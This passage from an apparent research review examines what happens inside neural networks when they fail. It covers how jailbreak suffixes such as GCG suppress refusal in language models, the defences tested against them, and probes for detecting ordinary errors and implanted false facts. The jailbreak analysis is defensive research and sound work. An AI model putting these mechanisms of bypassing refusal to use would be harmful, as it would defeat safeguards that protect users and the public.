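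They also ran the test in the other direction, which Rathi and Yu did not do for images. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each pair containing one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The effect is therefore concentrated in a few positions in the text, but the test doesn't show whether it is also concentrated in a few neurons, because the researchers copied the complete attention output at those positions in every layer.

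To measure how strongly a suffix influences the last template token, they calculated its dominance:

dominance = (suffix's contribution · total attention output) ÷ ‖total attention output‖²

The dominance scores of the contributing tokens add up to 1. If the contributions total (2, 0) and the suffix contributes (1.5, 0.5), the suffix's dominance is 3/4. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The request's own contribution almost disappeared in successful attacks.

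This is better evidence of abnormal activity than a before-and-after comparison, because the controls also add text to the request. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in one layer had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. The correlation persisted when the researchers measured dominance only in failed attacks, so it isn't just a by-product of the model agreeing to answer.

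Text classifiers built from language models offer a closer comparison with image classifiers, because their inputs have labels. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, found that correcting only the last token's activations at one layer gave little protection. The next layer's attention can bring the disturbance back from earlier tokens. They proved that the remaining change in the last token's attention output is at least

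‖ Σ αₜ W Δₜ ‖ − error terms

Here Δₜ is the disturbance at an earlier token t, αₜ is the last token's attention weight on token t, and W is the matrix that attention applies to each token's activations. Suppose the last token puts 20% of its attention on each of two earlier tokens with the same disturbance, and W leaves the disturbance unchanged. Even after a perfect correction of the last token, 40% of that disturbance returns in the next layer. If the disturbances cancel or the error terms are large, the bound does not guarantee any leakage.

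The two studies are compatible. Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened at several positions and in every layer, so the disturbance could not return through attention in a later layer. An attack can therefore depend on a short passage of text and still withstand a repair at one point in the network.

### Do jailbreaks reroute the computation?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the connections between features. An attribution graph shows which features are active for an input and how strongly each one influences the next. The researchers built these graphs for Llama 2 7B Chat, using transcoders with 4,096 features in each of the first six layers.

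They estimated the weight of a connection as the first feature's activation times the gradient of the second feature's input with respect to it. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the path's strength A. The path-rerouting score is the average, over the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph, of

|A under attack − A for clean prompt| ÷ A for clean prompt

A path with connections of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If an attack raises the second connection to 0.8, the strength becomes 0.4 and the path's score is 1.

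The study compared 30 attacked prompts with clean ones, and only four attacks succeeded. The table gives the correlation between success and four measures of change. It also gives results for the same analysis over the first 16 layers.

| | First 6 layers | First 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features without a match | 0.210 | −0.119 |
| Number of suppressed features | −0.127 | −0.180 |
| Number of new features | 0.163 | −0.111 |
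| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.213 |

Only the path-rerouting result for the first six layers was statistically significant (p = 0.010). This evidence is too weak to support Wagle and colleagues' conclusion that successful jailbreaks redirect the computation around safety mechanisms. Only four jailbreaks succeeded, so one different outcome could change the correlation considerably, and the result was no longer significant when they included more layers.

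They attribute the weaker result to poor transcoders in the added layers. But two of the original six layers also had poor transcoders, which captured only 21% and 44% of the variation in those layers' activations. The path-rerouting scores from the two analyses also had almost no correlation (−0.059), so the scores do not seem to measure the same thing.

Another problem is that each clean prompt was a harmless request rather than the harmful request without the attack, so a change in the graph may reflect the change of subject. When the researchers tried 500 more pairs on unrelated topics, the two graphs in each pair had no paths in common and every path-rerouting score was zero.

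They also set the three most strongly activated new features to zero in each successful attack. This did not restore refusal in any of the four cases, although their abstract says that targeted interventions improved robustness. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features. This may be right, but the test doesn't show how widely the effects are spread, because the three features made up only about 15% of the new activation, and a strongly activated feature may have little effect on the answer.

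### Do adversarial suffixes share features?

If attacks on different models depend on the same internal weakness, their suffixes should activate similar features. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran suffixes made for different models through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and used the Jaccard index to compare the most active features.

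The average index was 0.36 between two adversarial suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and random text. For two lists of 100 features, these values correspond to about 53 and 17 shared features. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a common set of features, and that this explains why a suffix made for one model can work on another.

However, random texts also resembled one another, with an average index of 0.33. The table shows the results for each SAE and for two attack methods, GCG and BEAST.

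| | Between suffixes | Between random texts | Suffixes and random texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, GCG | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 9B, BEAST | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 8B, GCG | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, BEAST | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, BEAST | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Suffixes clearly activate different features from random text. But Llama is the only model in which the suffixes resemble one another more than random texts do. The shared features might reflect the suffixes' odd appearance and have little to do with their effect on refusal. Comparing successful suffixes with failed ones of the same kind would help separate these explanations.

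### Does intervening restore refusal?

Saiyed and colleagues also replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model ran. They generated new attack suffixes against the altered models, so the attacks took the SAE into account. Across six models, GCG had a median success rate of 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. For BEAST, the median was 19.35% without the SAE and 9.7% with it.

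The SAE reconstruction also changed how the models handled harmful requests without an attack suffix. The average share of these requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 30.9% to 16.0%, though in Llama 8B it rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. The success rate of BEAST also rose in Llama 8B, from 12.4% to 17.0%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the protection comes from removing features that the attack needs.

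Stevinson and colleagues found almost no such protection in most of the CLIP layers they tested. The amount of information the SAE preserves may explain some of the difference. Suffixes made for the original Gemma 2 9B succeeded against it 77.3% of the time. With an SAE in place, they succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE used about 11 features per token, and 21.2% when it used about 310. The coarser reconstruction blocked more attacks but also discarded more of the model's ordinary activity.

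Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened more narrowly. They ranked the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention score and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The success rate of GCG fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen 2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The protection may shrink under a stronger attack, as with the ten units that Xu and colleagues switched off in an image classifier. The test used suffixes made without accounting for the defence, so it shows that the contributions matter to those attacks, but not that new attacks would need them.

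Chua and colleagues instead trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. For a harmful request, part of the training loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the target value. The loss is zero once both similarities reach m. The method, HARC, also applies a similar loss while the model is answering. It cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from linking the directions.

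### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The correct label for a picture of a truck doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, but whether a language model should refuse a request depends on rules its developers chose, and reasonable people may disagree about borderline cases. The measured success of an attack also depends on who or what judges the answers. On three collections of jailbreak prompts, inserting an SAE reduced average attack success from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automated judge, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. When measured by a test that looked for phrases typical of refusals, attack success rose slightly, from 96.0% to 96.9%.

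Restoring refusal is also easier than restoring a correct class, because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, as the steering experiments by Joad and colleagues illustrate. Such a model is useless, so an intervention has restored the right behaviour only if the model still answers harmless requests.

A jailbreak can also succeed when the model represents the request correctly. The persona attack suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness direction active. This is closer to the hypothesis Dong and colleagues rejected for ordinary image classifiers, that the representation still matches the input but the network produces the wrong output from it.

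An attack on an image classifier has to raise another class's score above the true class's score. A jailbreak can succeed by preventing a trained refusal from starting, because the model can already answer the request. This may be why one direction in the model's activations, or a few token positions before the answer, can have such a large effect on refusal. An image classifier may not have a similarly simple control for telling a truck from a bird.

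## Do ordinary mistakes look the same from the inside?

Networks also misclassify photographs and give false answers when nobody has tampered with the input. Most of the evidence about what happens inside a failing network comes from attacks, so it may or may not apply to these ordinary mistakes.

Attacks are easier to study than ordinary mistakes. Researchers can compare an attacked image with the original and attribute any difference in activations to the attack, but a photograph that the network simply gets wrong has no such original for comparison. Attacks also produce as many confident errors as researchers want, while a classifier that is 98.8% accurate makes only about 120 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Dong and colleagues used attacked images to conclude that, in networks generally, neurons with apparently clear meanings don't truly detect objects.

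Findings may not generalise from attacks to ordinary mistakes, because an attack searches for the worst change within the limits it is given and may produce activations that natural images never do. Even ordinary damage to an image can affect a network differently from an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian noise disturbed the early layers in a different pattern. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, accuracy on damaged images rose with accuracy on clean ones, while accuracy under attack stayed low.

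### Errors, unfamiliar images and attacks in the same network

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) compared the logits from several kinds of failure. Their digit classifier was 99.65% accurate and made too few natural mistakes to study, so they pasted a small black square onto test images and kept the ones the network then misclassified. They also used random noise, pictures from other collections and three attacks.

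The highest logit averaged 16.5 for ordinary digits and between 3.4 and 10.8 for the attacks. This difference may not affect the network's confidence, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, logits of 22 and 12 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 2.

The researchers then trained a small network to recognise failures from the logits alone. The table gives the AUC for separating a CIFAR-10 classifier's failures from its correct predictions.

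| | Softmax confidence | Detector using logits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.676 | 0.698 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.926 | 0.997 |

The classifier was usually more confident about images attacked with the basic iterative method than about images it classified correctly, but the detector could still identify the attacked images from the logits. The logits hardly helped it detect ordinary mistakes, even though it had trained on examples of both. The signs of the attack were therefore mostly missing from ordinary mistakes.

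The errors were also artificial, and the logits are only the last step of the computation. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) compares each original image, in earlier layers too, with an attacked version and a version with equally large random noise. The attacked images moved towards the wrong class in the later layers. On average, the original images were already closer to that class than to the others, so attacks may often exaggerate a confusion the network is already prone to. Testing this would require natural mistakes between the same pairs of classes, which the comparison did not include.

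### Can attack detectors predict ordinary errors?

If ordinary mistakes involved the same abnormal activity as attacks, measures that detect attacks should also predict ordinary mistakes. The Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average is a good measure to test, because it detected most kinds of attack well in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with softmax confidence on natural failures in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They ranked predictions by each score, discarded the least trusted ones step by step, and averaged the error rate among those that remained, so a lower average is better. Suppose a classifier makes one mistake on four images. If the mistake ranks last, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it ranks third, they are 0, 0, 1/3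 and 1/4, which average 0.15.

The table gives the results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Damaged, for example by blur or noise | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen members of known groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
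| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The distance was better for two of the three collections of new classes, but worse for mistakes on familiar, damaged, or slightly unfamiliar images. One likely reason is that the distance relies mainly on the directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found to carry little information about the class. The network can misclassify a photograph of an ambiguous animal even when the photograph looks normal in those directions.

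Jaeger and colleagues also found that none of the other published methods they tested beat confidence across the whole range of failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports the same result for medical images, where the alternatives included scores based on intermediate layers.

Rounding can make a model's confidence look like a worse detector of errors than it is. When a transformer gives many answers probabilities very close to 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, so those answers can no longer be ranked by confidence. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUC for detecting errors from 0.949 to 0.859. Researchers who overlook this could conclude that a measure of internal activity detects errors better than confidence does, when the difference comes only from rounding.

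### When the usual background is missing

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021), Singla, Nushi and colleagues asked what natural failures have in common. They studied an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To describe the images, they used features from the last hidden layer of a second, adversarially trained ResNet-50, because people can recognise these features more easily. For each class, they picked the 20 features most informative about whether the first network failed, then trained a small decision tree to separate its failures from its successes.

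The ordinary network misclassified 30.9% of purse images. Among those that only weakly activated a feature for buckles, the error rate was 41.8%. This group contained 64% of all the errors on purses, which implies an error rate of about 21% for the rest. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when a feature for dog collars was weak. For monasteries, splitting the images by greenery in the background isolated a group with an error rate almost 25 percentage points above the average.

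To check whether people could understand the features, the researchers showed 1,200 of them to 312 crowd workers, using example images, heatmaps and images altered to strengthen the feature. On average, workers found more than 800 of the features fairly easy to describe. The researchers also gave 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft two groups of failures each, this time from the adversarially trained network. All 14 could describe the features behind at least one group, and ten could do so for both. One practitioner noticed that the network seemed to use hair to recognise seat belts. To fix the failures, practitioners most often proposed collecting more data.

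The method describes pictures on which the ordinary network fails, not what happens inside it. The links are also correlations, and the researchers found them in the training images because these offered many more examples per class. Still, they suggest that a network can fail without any abnormal activity. If it has learned to recognise purses partly by their buckles, it may miss a purse that has no buckle, even though its buckle neuron is correctly inactive.

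### Reading a language model's coming mistake

Language models offer another way to look for signs of ordinary error, because researchers can read their activations before they answer. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations h at the last token of each question. As with the refusal direction, they subtracted one average from another, here the average for questions that the model went on to answer incorrectly from the average for those it answered correctly. This gave a direction w. A new question's score is

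score = (h − μ) · w ÷ ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a correct answer.

The researchers found the direction using trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with a classifier trained on trivia that used only the question's text, and with the confidence the model gave when prompted. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
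|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The direction carried over well to other factual questions but was no better than guessing on word problems. In the five other models tested, the question text predicted success on trivia better than the direction did, though predictions based on the text usually carried over less well to other questions.

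Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar divide when they trained a separate probe for each of seven sets of questions. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not carry over. The probes' directions were mostly far apart, and training on all the other tasks together did not solve the problem, so there seems to be no single internal sign of a wrong answer.

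The outcome may also be harder to predict when the model does more work after reading the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success on mathematics problems from activations recorded before it began to answer. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the signal was still present but harder for a linear probe to detect.

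Some apparent successes come from flawed tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six popular datasets for detecting false answers put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of them, comparing the wording of the answers gave an AUC of 0.98 without looking inside the model. On a dataset without this leak, the best probes still reached about 0.91. On another, which tests whether answers are faithful to a supplied document, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

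### Do activations add anything to confidence?

Neither Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Studies that make this comparison generally find a smaller advantage for probes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds activations to a detector that already uses information from the output. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the AUC rose by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.029 and 0.060.

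*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.677 for a probe and 0.703 for the model's confidence on code written by Qwen2.5-Coder. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict when misleading shortcuts will affect a model's answers to physics questions. The probe scored 0.033 higher than a measure of the model's uncertainty, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

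Activations can also reveal that a question is hard without revealing anything about the particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates these signals by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they still helped distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

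### Mistakes that resemble correct recall

A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may be using a real association, since the two names often appear together, but a model that invents a birthplace for an obscure person has no such association to use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these two kinds of false answer look different inside the model.

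The researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classified a false answer as an associated error if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers. Associated errors made up 16% of the 8,787 false answers from Llama 3 8B. The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers.

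| AUC for Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The other errors were easy to recognise, but associated errors looked much like correct answers, and the model's confidence did not help tell them apart. This is partly because the researchers defined associated errors by their strong dependence on the subject. However, disrupting the activations at the subject's name, a test they did not use to sort the errors, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

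Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Training the model to decline questions that led to associated errors also worked poorly. It learned to refuse only 33% of new questions of this kind, compared with 82% of new questions that led to other errors.

Even these errors may leave a faint trace, since an AUC of 0.69 is better than guessing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained to accept false facts. The implanted claims came to resemble true statements on standard probes, but a probe trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods still identified most of them. Facts added late in training may leave marks that false associations learned from ordinary text do not.

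There is no general reason for a mistake to show in a network's internal activity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation. A class absent from training or an obscure name can leave a sign because the network lacks the patterns it normally uses, and its confidence often falls too. But a network that has confidently learned a false association may use the same patterns in the same way as when it is right.
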